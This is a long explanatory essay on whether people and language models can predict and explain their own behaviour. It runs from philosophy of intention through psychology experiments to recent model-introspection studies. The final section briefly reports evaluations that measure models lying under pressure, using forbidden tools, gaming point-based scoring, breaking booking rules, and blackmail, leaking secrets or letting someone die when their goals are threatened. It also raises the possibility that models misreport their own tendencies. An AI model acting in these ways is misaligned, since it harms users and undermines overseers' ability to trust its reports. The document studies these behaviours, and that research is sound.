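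Anscombe calls a person's knowledge of what he is intentionally doing practical knowledge. He has it without observing himself, and it helps bring about the action. By contrast, someone like Anscombe's detective, who follows a shopper and records what he buys, gets his knowledge from purchases that would have happened without the detective. Liu and Price describe this as a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while an intention should make the world fit it.

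The shopper's account of his own action can still be false, as when he picks up margarine and announces that he is buying butter. Anscombe's point is that he should then correct the purchase rather than his statement. But a list is also an instruction, and a person can have an instruction without knowing whether he will carry it out. The example therefore explains how practical knowledge differs from observation, but not when a person's account of his own action amounts to knowledge.

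### Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs

David Velleman argues in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and that this belief tends to make itself true. He thinks people want to understand their own conduct. If a woman believes that she will leave at six and then stays, she will find her behaviour puzzling. The wish to avoid this adds to her other reasons for leaving, so the belief helps cause the departure it predicts. The belief is a fixed point, like a forecast that still comes true after it is announced.

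A belief can make itself true without being an intention. An insomniac who believes she will lie awake may lie awake because of that belief, but she does not intend to. Velleman therefore counts such a belief as an intention only if the person holds it because she wants it to come true and is aware that this is why she holds it.

The main objection to views of this kind, which the philosopher Paul Grice raised in the 1970s, is that a person normally needs evidence before she believes something. Before the woman makes up her mind, nothing indicates that she will leave at six rather than at seven. If wanting to leave at six then leads her to believe that she will, her belief seems to be wishful thinking.

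Velleman replies that she has what he calls epistemic freedom. If she believes that she will leave at six, her belief is good evidence that she will, and the same is true of seven. She may therefore adopt either belief, because it will have evidence in its favour as soon as she adopts it. Joyce accepts this reply, and agrees that the process would be wishful thinking if the beliefs were not self-fulfilling.

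This is a good reply if the woman already has reason to think that her beliefs of this kind come true. Suppose she has left on time on 95 of the last 100 evenings, whatever time she had settled on. Her record supports the general claim that she leaves when she intends to, but it isn't evidence that she will leave at six rather than seven. The objection is much stronger against someone who has no such record.

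Liu and Price think much of the remaining dispute is about words. For Ramsey, forming an intention gives a person evidence about what she will do, but the intention is not itself a belief. For Joyce and Velleman, the intention includes a belief about what she will do. On both accounts, she decides by weighing her reasons for acting, not by working out what she is likely to do.

### The carbon copier

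Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies at once. The man doubts that the pressure will reach the bottom sheet. If ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally, because that was what he was trying to do. But he did not know, or even confidently believe, that he was making them.

This is a counterexample to the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. A defender of Anscombe could reply that the man knows he is pressing hard and knows why. That is true, but he is also intentionally making ten copies, and he does not know that he is doing so.

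The case is also a problem for Velleman, because the man seems to intend to make ten copies without believing he will. Velleman could reply that the man intends only to press hard, with ten copies as his goal. But then a person could do something intentionally without intending to do it, which is at least surprising.

Joyce's notation helps to locate the difficulty. He writes dA for the decision to do A. He assumes that an agent who sees A as under her control is certain that the decision will lead to the act, so

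P(A/dA) = 1.

This is roughly right for the diner, but for the carbon copier P(A/dA) may be only 0.6. Deciding can make him certain that he will press hard, but he has to estimate how many copies he will get from what he knows about pens and carbon paper. So a person has practical knowledge only of what they can reliably control.

### The relapsing smoker

A smoker resolves to quit. She has quit nine times before and started again within a month each time. If she says "I will never smoke again", her record is strong evidence that she is wrong. But she can hardly resolve to quit unless she regards quitting as up to her.

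On Anscombe's account, if the smoker lights a cigarette in three weeks, the mistake will be in what she does, not in her resolution to quit. This is right, but it doesn't settle whether she should believe today that she will succeed. Hampshire and Hart hold that a person can become certain of what she will do by deciding to do it. That certainty would be unreasonable here, because she has decided to quit nine times before and failed each time.

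Velleman's account better explains why she should doubt herself. A belief that she will quit is justified only if such beliefs tend to make themselves true, and hers have not. But the account is too strict if it also says that intending to quit requires believing that she will, since it then seems to follow that she cannot reasonably intend to quit. She can resolve to quit and try her hardest while thinking that she will probably fail, much as the carbon copier presses hard without expecting to make ten copies.

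Part of the difficulty is that her resolution covers many choices. She can decide now whether to smoke the cigarette in her hand, but today's resolution can at most influence the choice she will face at a party in three weeks. Ramsey thought a person could ask of her future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating herself from her future self. Joyce likewise holds that a person is free to ignore evidence only about the act she is currently deliberating on.

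The smoker should therefore predict her later choices. Suppose she thinks her chance of relapsing is 80 per cent if she goes to the party and 30 per cent if she stays at home. She then has a good reason to stay at home. Her forecasts may be inaccurate, as people's forecasts of their own conduct often are, but ignoring nine relapses would be worse.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the thesis as the view that someone deliberating about what to do cannot rationally consider evidence about what they are likely to do. The smoker is a counterexample if the thesis covers her future choices. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also concludes that the arguments against self-prediction do not justify a blanket ban on using it in deliberation. It adds that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow still have some force for people who fall short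 of them.

The smoker can also misuse her prediction. She might reason, "I will start again anyway, so I may as well smoke this one." The evidence about next month does not settle whether she smokes now, and if she acts as though it does, she helps make the prediction true. If she instead stays away from the party, she uses the same evidence and still makes the choice herself.

### Neither above nor alongside

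A decision is not a comment in Ryle's sense, because the conduct depends on it. When a woman decides to leave at six, she leaves because of that decision, and if she stays, she has failed to do what she intended. Ryle's doubts about careful self-prediction do not apply to decisions either. A diner who has just decided on white wine usually knows what she will order, because she knows it from choosing the wine rather than from studying herself.

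Practical knowledge is closer to the complementary view, since an intention, like a recipe, guides the conduct it describes. But a recipe can be complete before anyone starts cooking, and a cook can read it without meaning to follow it. Someone who intends to leave at six is already committed to leaving, so she is not consulting a separate description of what she will do. She also does not have to interpret her decision before acting on it, so Löfgren's question of how a description gets its interpretation does not arise in the same way. She may still have no idea how her brain turns the decision into movement.

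## How accurately do people explain and predict their own conduct?

A diner who chooses white wine may be wrong about why she prefers it and about what she will order next month. Psychologists have tested both explanations and predictions of this kind. Explanations are harder to check, because the experimenter has to know what caused a choice to judge whether the person has named the cause. Experimenters usually find the cause by varying one feature of the situation and seeing whether people's choices change with it.

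### Reasons that were not causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

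In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the brand name Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports did not match the actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for another the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

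People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it increased the passage's impact.

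Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application in which five facts varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not read the application guessed how each fact would influence their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and a negative number means the two tend to go in opposite directions.

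| Judgment | Women's reports and true effects | Observers' guesses and women's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were right about what influenced their judgment of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a test for privileged access, meaning information people have about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

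Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found clear evidence that the women had some access to their mental processes. One weakness is that the correlations compare group averages, which can hide accurate individual reports. Suppose the spilled coffee makes five women like the applicant more and five like her less, and each woman reports her own reaction correctly. On average, they report no effect. Ten observers who all guess that the coffee made no difference would have the same average, even though they would be wrong about every woman.

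Another criticism, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might truthfully report that she compared the pairs and that the last one seemed the sheerest, without knowing why it seemed so. This is a fair defence of her account of the comparison, but not of her denial that position influenced her, because that denial is a claim about causes.

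Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life. But they admitted that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

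The stocking study shows that the shoppers' reasons were wrong as a group, but it cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong, since some would have chosen the same pair in any position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

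When people chose between two pictures of faces and were then handed the one they had rejected, they noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including the swaps that people later claimed in an interview to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some trace of the original reason could survive.

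The same laboratory later swapped samples of jam and tea in a similar test, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. The main dispute is whether people who say nothing have failed to notice the swap.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and on eight of thirty trials the computer showed them the wrong photograph as their choice. They reported 56.4 per cent of these swaps at the time. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped trials. Counting both kinds of report, people identified 92.1 per cent of the swaps, and they wrongly picked an average of fewer than one unswapped trial each. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after a normal trial, even when they did not report the swap. A second experiment,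 with 23 people and photographs of faces, also found that people failed to report swaps they had detected.

Ten of the 41 people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in three experiments that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). But Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original study had ruled out the possibility that people were merely afraid to speak up.

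The newer evidence makes it likely that people generally notice far more than 13 per cent of swaps, but it does not show that the original participants noticed most of theirs. The computer experiment had more swaps, gave people five seconds to look before they spoke and involved no sleight of hand. A wider pupil also shows only that the brain has registered something unexpected, and the person may not know what it was.

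People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Of the ten people who reported no swaps, eight said they had noticed the change but had still given reasons for choosing the wrong photographs. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker remembers why she chose something, or even that she believes she chose it.

### Forecasts for oneself and for others

Predictions are easier to check than explanations. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students to predict whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and whether their fellow students would. The table gives the results, as reported in *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), along with those of two similar studies. One used a Prisoner's Dilemma game. The other concerned an American presidential election, and its predictions about others came from students who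 knew a few facts about the person they were judging.

| Conduct | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The last column shows that the students overestimated everyone's generosity, but their own much more. They predicted that they would be more generous than the average student, which cannot be true on average. That gap came from overestimating themselves, not from being too cynical about others.

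People can overestimate how likely they are to act and still know whether they are more or less likely to act than others. Suppose 90 of 100 people say they will vote and the other ten say they won't. If 60 of the 90 vote and none of the ten do, the group's forecast is 30 percentage points too high, but the ten were all right. Psychologists measure this relative accuracy by correlating people's forecasts with what they do. In one voting study, the correlation was 0.51 for people's forecasts about themselves, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for forecasts by strangers who knew five facts about them.

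People also underestimate how much circumstances affect them. Dunning describes a study in which students imagined an assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether they were alone or in a group of three, but expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72 per cent when alone to 50 per cent in a group. When the experimenters actually spilled the pieces, the rate fell from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. The students had overestimated how helpful other people are. They had judged the effect of the group on others quite well, but expected no such effect on themselves.

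### How long will it take?

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied the common error of underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 |
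| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30 per cent of the students finished by the time they had predicted, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case prediction. Buehler and colleagues found similar errors for other tasks, both academic and non-academic. People did not underestimate how long other people would take. Later researchers have found the bias many times, and *Backward planning* cites examples from personal, academic and office work.

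### Intentions and track records

Forecasts of good deeds and of finishing times go wrong in much the same way. *On the psychology of self-prediction* contrasts an inside approach, in which a person imagines how the event will unfold, with an outside approach, in which she looks at the base rate, meaning how often similar events have turned out a certain way. Someone predicting her own conduct tends to start from what she now intends. An observer can't feel her intention, so he relies more on her record or on what people generally do. Dunning reports the same contrast for exams, where students predict their own marks from the mark they are aiming for and other students' marks from past marks.

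A plan can be too optimistic even if each part of it is realistic. Suppose a thesis has ten stages, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going to plan, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go to plan is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A student who bases her finishing date on the most likely outcome for each stage will therefore probably miss it. An estimate based on how long similar theses took would allow for delays such as a broken printer or flu without her having to foresee them.

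Students usually know that they have finished work late before. But when Buehler and colleagues asked about earlier delays, students blamed unusual events that seemed unlikely to happen again. The optimistic bias in their forecasts disappeared when the experimenters told them to connect their past experience with the current forecast. Recalling the past may not be enough on its own, because in later experiments, people who remembered finishing projects later than they had predicted were no less optimistic about the current one.

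Other remedies have a mixed record. *Backward planning* found that people allowed more time for a task when they started from the finished task and worked back through the steps. In an earlier experiment, listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam reduced students' overconfidence, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

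People can reasonably predict their conduct from their intentions, but it is a mistake to treat every intention as equally reliable. A woman who has just decided to leave work at six has good reason to expect that she will, as the earlier discussion of practical knowledge explained. Leaving takes one decision, which she carries out soon afterwards, whereas finishing a thesis takes hundreds and also depends on a library and a supervisor.

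### When the forecast changes the conduct

In all these studies, making a prediction may have affected what people did. The psychologist Steven Sherman showed this effect in 1980. In one experiment, he telephoned people in Bloomington, Indiana, and asked them to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About 48 per cent predicted that they would. When a caller later made the real request, 31 per cent of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of a separate group who had not.

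The 4 per cent is the rate among people who were not asked for a forecast, and the forecast of 48 per cent was far above it. But making the forecast raised the rate to 31 per cent, which removed more than half of the error. Sherman called such errors self-erasing and found the same pattern in two other experiments. If forecasting also made the students more likely to buy daffodils, fewer than 43 per cent would have bought one without being asked to predict, and their forecasts were even less accurate than they appeared.

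Anthony Greenwald and colleagues applied the idea to elections in a 1987 study. They telephoned students a day or two before a presidential election and asked some of them whether they expected to vote. Of the students who were asked, 87 per cent voted, compared with 62 per cent of those who were not. A similar test found no statistically significant effect on voter registration, and a larger experiment by other researchers, published in 2003, found no effect on turnout.

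Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that the effect is real but usually much smaller than Sherman found. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests of how asking people about their intentions or future behaviour affects what they do, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomised trials on health, and found an effect of 0.09. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise that share to about 61 per cent, and 0.09 would raise it to about 54 per cent. Even these averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

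### Who knows what about a person?

Strangers given five facts about people predicted their voting almost as well as the people themselves did, but voting is a public act. The psychologist Simine Vazire argued in 2010 that who judges a person best depends on the trait. People can feel their own anxiety, while their friends have to infer it from outward signs. But people may be unwilling to see themselves clearly on highly desirable traits, such as intelligence, and their friends have less reason to be biased about these.

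In one study, 165 people rated their own traits and were rated by friends and strangers. They then completed tasks that measured their behaviour, including an intelligence test and a group discussion. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety, and friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. For traits such as talkativeness, which are easy to see and not very flattering or unflattering, self-ratings and ratings by friends and strangers were about equally accurate.

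In an earlier study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl (2008) had people wear a device that recorded short stretches of sound from their daily lives over four days, then counted how often the wearers talked, laughed or argued. People who knew the wearers well predicted these frequencies about as accurately as the wearers did. Combining the two sets of ratings gave better predictions than either alone, because each group knew something the other did not.

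People who know someone can sometimes predict important outcomes in that person's life better than the person can. Dunning cites studies in which roommates and parents predicted the length of a student's romance more accurately than the student did, and colleagues' ratings predicted surgeons' exam results better than the surgeons' own ratings did.

Vazire's results qualify Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. Someone may have no privileged access to why she preferred a pair of stockings and still know better than her friends how nervous she is. Whether people know themselves depends on the trait or act in question, just as whether a description is complete depends on what it is supposed to cover.

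### Which errors could better information remove?

People could avoid much of the error in their forecasts of charity and finishing times by using information they already have. The students who overestimated their own generosity predicted their classmates' generosity much more accurately, and a student who knows that her last four essays were late can use that record to forecast the fifth. This optimism also varies between groups, so it is not an unavoidable result of predicting oneself. Dunning describes a summer school on Mallorca where children from countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave away as many as they had predicted.

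To judge whether position helps explain her choice, a shopper has to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been laid out in a different order. She cannot learn this by introspection, because she saw only one arrangement. Nisbett and Wilson detected the effect of position by comparing the choices of many people. She could still learn about it by reading their results, or by testing herself on many arrangements without knowing which pair was which.

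Sherman's experiment is closer to the theoretical limits on self-prediction, because the forecast changed the conduct. But a forecaster who understood the effect could allow for it. Suppose the rate of agreement rises linearly with the share of people who predict that they will agree, from 4 per cent if nobody does to 31 per cent if 48 per cent do. If about 9 per cent predicted that they would agree, about 9 per cent would then do so, and the group's forecast would be correct. People who did the opposite of whatever they predicted could not forecast correctly however much they knew, but Sherman's volunteers moved towards their predictions.

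## Can language models predict their own behaviour?

Sherman's volunteers became more likely to collect for charity after forecasting whether they would, and he could not make them forget the forecast before testing them. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how likely each word is to come next. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the experimenter can ask for a forecast in one session and set the task in another, where the forecast cannot influence the result.

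The experimenter can also give a model the same task in many separate sessions, whereas a person asked the same question repeatedly would remember her earlier answers. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" in 12 of 20 sessions, its rate for "cat" is about 60 per cent, and the experimenter can compare this with the model's forecast.

### Training a model on its own record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed what became the standard test of whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. They gave models a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked them to predict the second character of their response to it. If they had asked for the whole response, a model could have ignored the question and completed the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

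At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, with the correct answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of prompts not used in training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

This improvement could come entirely from the examples, which would then teach another model just as much. So Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it seems to be using something that the record does not contain.

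| Model whose behaviour they predict | Accuracy of the self-trained model | Accuracy of the cross-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability might explain the second row but not the first. More examples did not close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

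In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. Although it had no new training in forecasting, on prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would also explain why the models could not beat the guesser at predicting whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, or what they would call the main character of a story. A model produces each word, or part of a word, in one pass through its network. It can perhaps simulate one word in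 a single pass, but a review takes hundreds of passes, and the model has to give its forecast before it could simulate them all.

The self-trained models also had no advantage at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and the cross-trained GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

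### The similarity objection

Suppose two sisters have almost the same taste in food. Each can predict what the other will order by asking herself what she would like. If one predicts her own order slightly better than her sister predicts it, that may only be because their tastes differ slightly.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to comparisons between models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. They tested 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's preference between two sentences by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them, and separately by asking it which was better English. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched the probabilities of a near-copy.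 Song and colleagues found that how well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, and that a model had no further advantage in matching its own.

These models had no training in self-prediction, so the experiment does not overturn the earlier result. But it offers another explanation for that result, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts part of it. The paper concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this does not show explicit awareness of how they process information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could simulate itself without representing its own internal states.

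This seems right, and it means similarity explains the advantage without removing it. An observer without privileged access has only the behavioural record, but a near-copy also has almost the same network and can run almost the same computation. So the model has an advantage over a less similar observer because it can run itself, which does not require it to look inside itself.

### Newer comparisons between models

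Later tests have given conflicting results on whether the advantage exists. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, using questions about how a model's behaviour would differ under changed conditions. It tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the cross-trained models did just as well.

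Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has four tasks, which models must do without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among ten models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its response | 38–60% |
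| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which of two actions it will choose after reasoning at length | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which of five similar questions led to a response it gave | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Guess a secret word from clues that another session of the same model wrote | 91–99% |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, one this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But unlike Binder's cross-trained models, the other models had not been trained on a record of the behaviour they were predicting, so they lacked ordinary evidence as well as any privileged access. The comparison also did not control for similarity between the models.

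Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and compared its immediate choices, its choices after reasoning, and its forecasts of those reasoned choices. Surprisingly, the forecasts were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. However, asking for a forecast may simply have made the model analyse the dilemma more carefully, which would not require self-knowledge. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, supports this reading. The request for a forecast made that model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

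### Do self-reports describe the model that gives them?

Most of these tasks concern a model's response to a single prompt. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model is more likely to ask about its tendencies, such as whether it lies under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured tendencies with nine evaluations:

- accuracy in different exam subjects
- abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees
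- choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- treating people differently according to their demographic group
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking rules for an insistent customer
- passing such a customer to a human agent
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when its goals are under threat

They tested six small and medium-sized models and three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each of the latter three with and without a reasoning mode, for twelve entries in total.

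Each evaluation measures how often a model shows some behaviour under several conditions. In the evaluation where a user disagrees with the model, the conditions are exam subjects. As in the voting studies, a correlation measures relative accuracy, which here means whether the model forecasts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives way more often. Blandfort and Pawar separately measured whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0 per cent for every subject, which they scored as a correlation of 0.

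They varied both the information a forecaster received and whose behaviour the question was about.

| Information | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates under other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
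| The model's rates under other conditions | Another model, about the first | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; their average is the forecast | 0.53 |

The questions about AI agents in general are the main control. If a model's answers drew on special knowledge of itself, they should have got worse when Blandfort and Pawar replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general". With the exact items, the answers were about equally good (0.24 and 0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, also made better forecasts from a model's record than the model that produced it.

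The figure of 0.35 is less striking than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. But a comparison without averaging gives a similar result. Models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so a model's answers described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

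When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behaviour of other models, forecasts based on the exact items still had a small correlation (0.12) with the remaining variation in behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, but a model that read the items carefully could also notice something about AI agents in general that the average had missed.

### How much is there to predict?

Measurement error also lowers these correlations. A model whose true rate is 30 per cent may easily abandon four or eight of 20 answers instead of six, so even a perfect forecaster would not match the measured rates exactly. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. If two sets of measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.9. They left out cases in which the measurements were too unreliable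 or the model always behaved the same way. With the exact items, the median forecast reached only 27 per cent of its ceiling, so noise does not explain the poor results.

A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 56 per cent. It was only about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard, and failing to find self-knowledge there means little. For obeying the airline's rules it was about 97 per cent. That failure is more informative, although a model that saw only the start of a long conversation with a customer also had to guess how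 the conversation would develop.

### A flattering bias

The word "you" did affect the answers. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models with only a description of the situation gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Students who expected to be more generous than their classmates had a similar bias.

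This may be partly because the two questions lead to different kinds of answer. When asked whether it would give in to a user, a model often answered "I would not" and put the rate at exactly 0, but when asked about a typical AI assistant, it estimated a frequency. The answer about itself resembles a statement of intention, which is a poor guide to behaviour unless the speaker usually does what it intends.

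The models might also have known their rates and concealed them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which respondents state only how many items on a list apply to them. Researchers add a sensitive item to some of the lists and compare the totals, so nobody has to admit to it directly. Across six models and four evaluations, the rates estimated this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This makes embarrassment an unlikely explanation, though Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

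The more capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

### Predicting the effect of a change

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) measures only whether a model's answers about its own behaviour are right, not where its self-knowledge comes from. The nine kinds of question include whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer, how likely the model is to answer correctly, and which part of a prompt affects its response most.

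Even capable models can fail to predict their own behaviour in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. When Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. In separate sessions, both models read the two versions and predicted that their answer would not change.

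Another example concerns how often a feature appears in a model's output. Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds how deeply brackets are nested, and to forecast how likely its program was to use any of a list of built-in functions. It reasoned that nearly everyone would use the function `max` and forecast 0.92. In five attempts, it used a listed function only once, a rate of 0.20. The score is 1 minus the square of the error:

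1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 1 − 0.5184 ≈ 0.48.

Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but the forecast was clearly too high. If a model used such a function 92 per cent of the time, it would use it once or not at all in only about one in 5,000 sets of five attempts.

That bad forecast scored 0.48, but someone who knew nothing about the model and said 0.5 would have scored 0.91. Raw scores can mislead in other tasks too. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore also calculate a skill score, which is the raw score minus the score of a dummy predictor. The dummy's predictions are based on the model's overall behaviour and not on the particular example, so for yes-or-no questions it always gives the more common answer. The model that always predicts no change has a skill score of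 0. Among the 18 models they ranked, more capable ones did not always have higher skill scores.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. To make the training examples, they had an auxiliary model propose edits to prompts, then checked whether the model in training changed its answer between the original and edited versions. Training on a mixture of question types raised the overall skill of all three models on prompts from sources not used in training.

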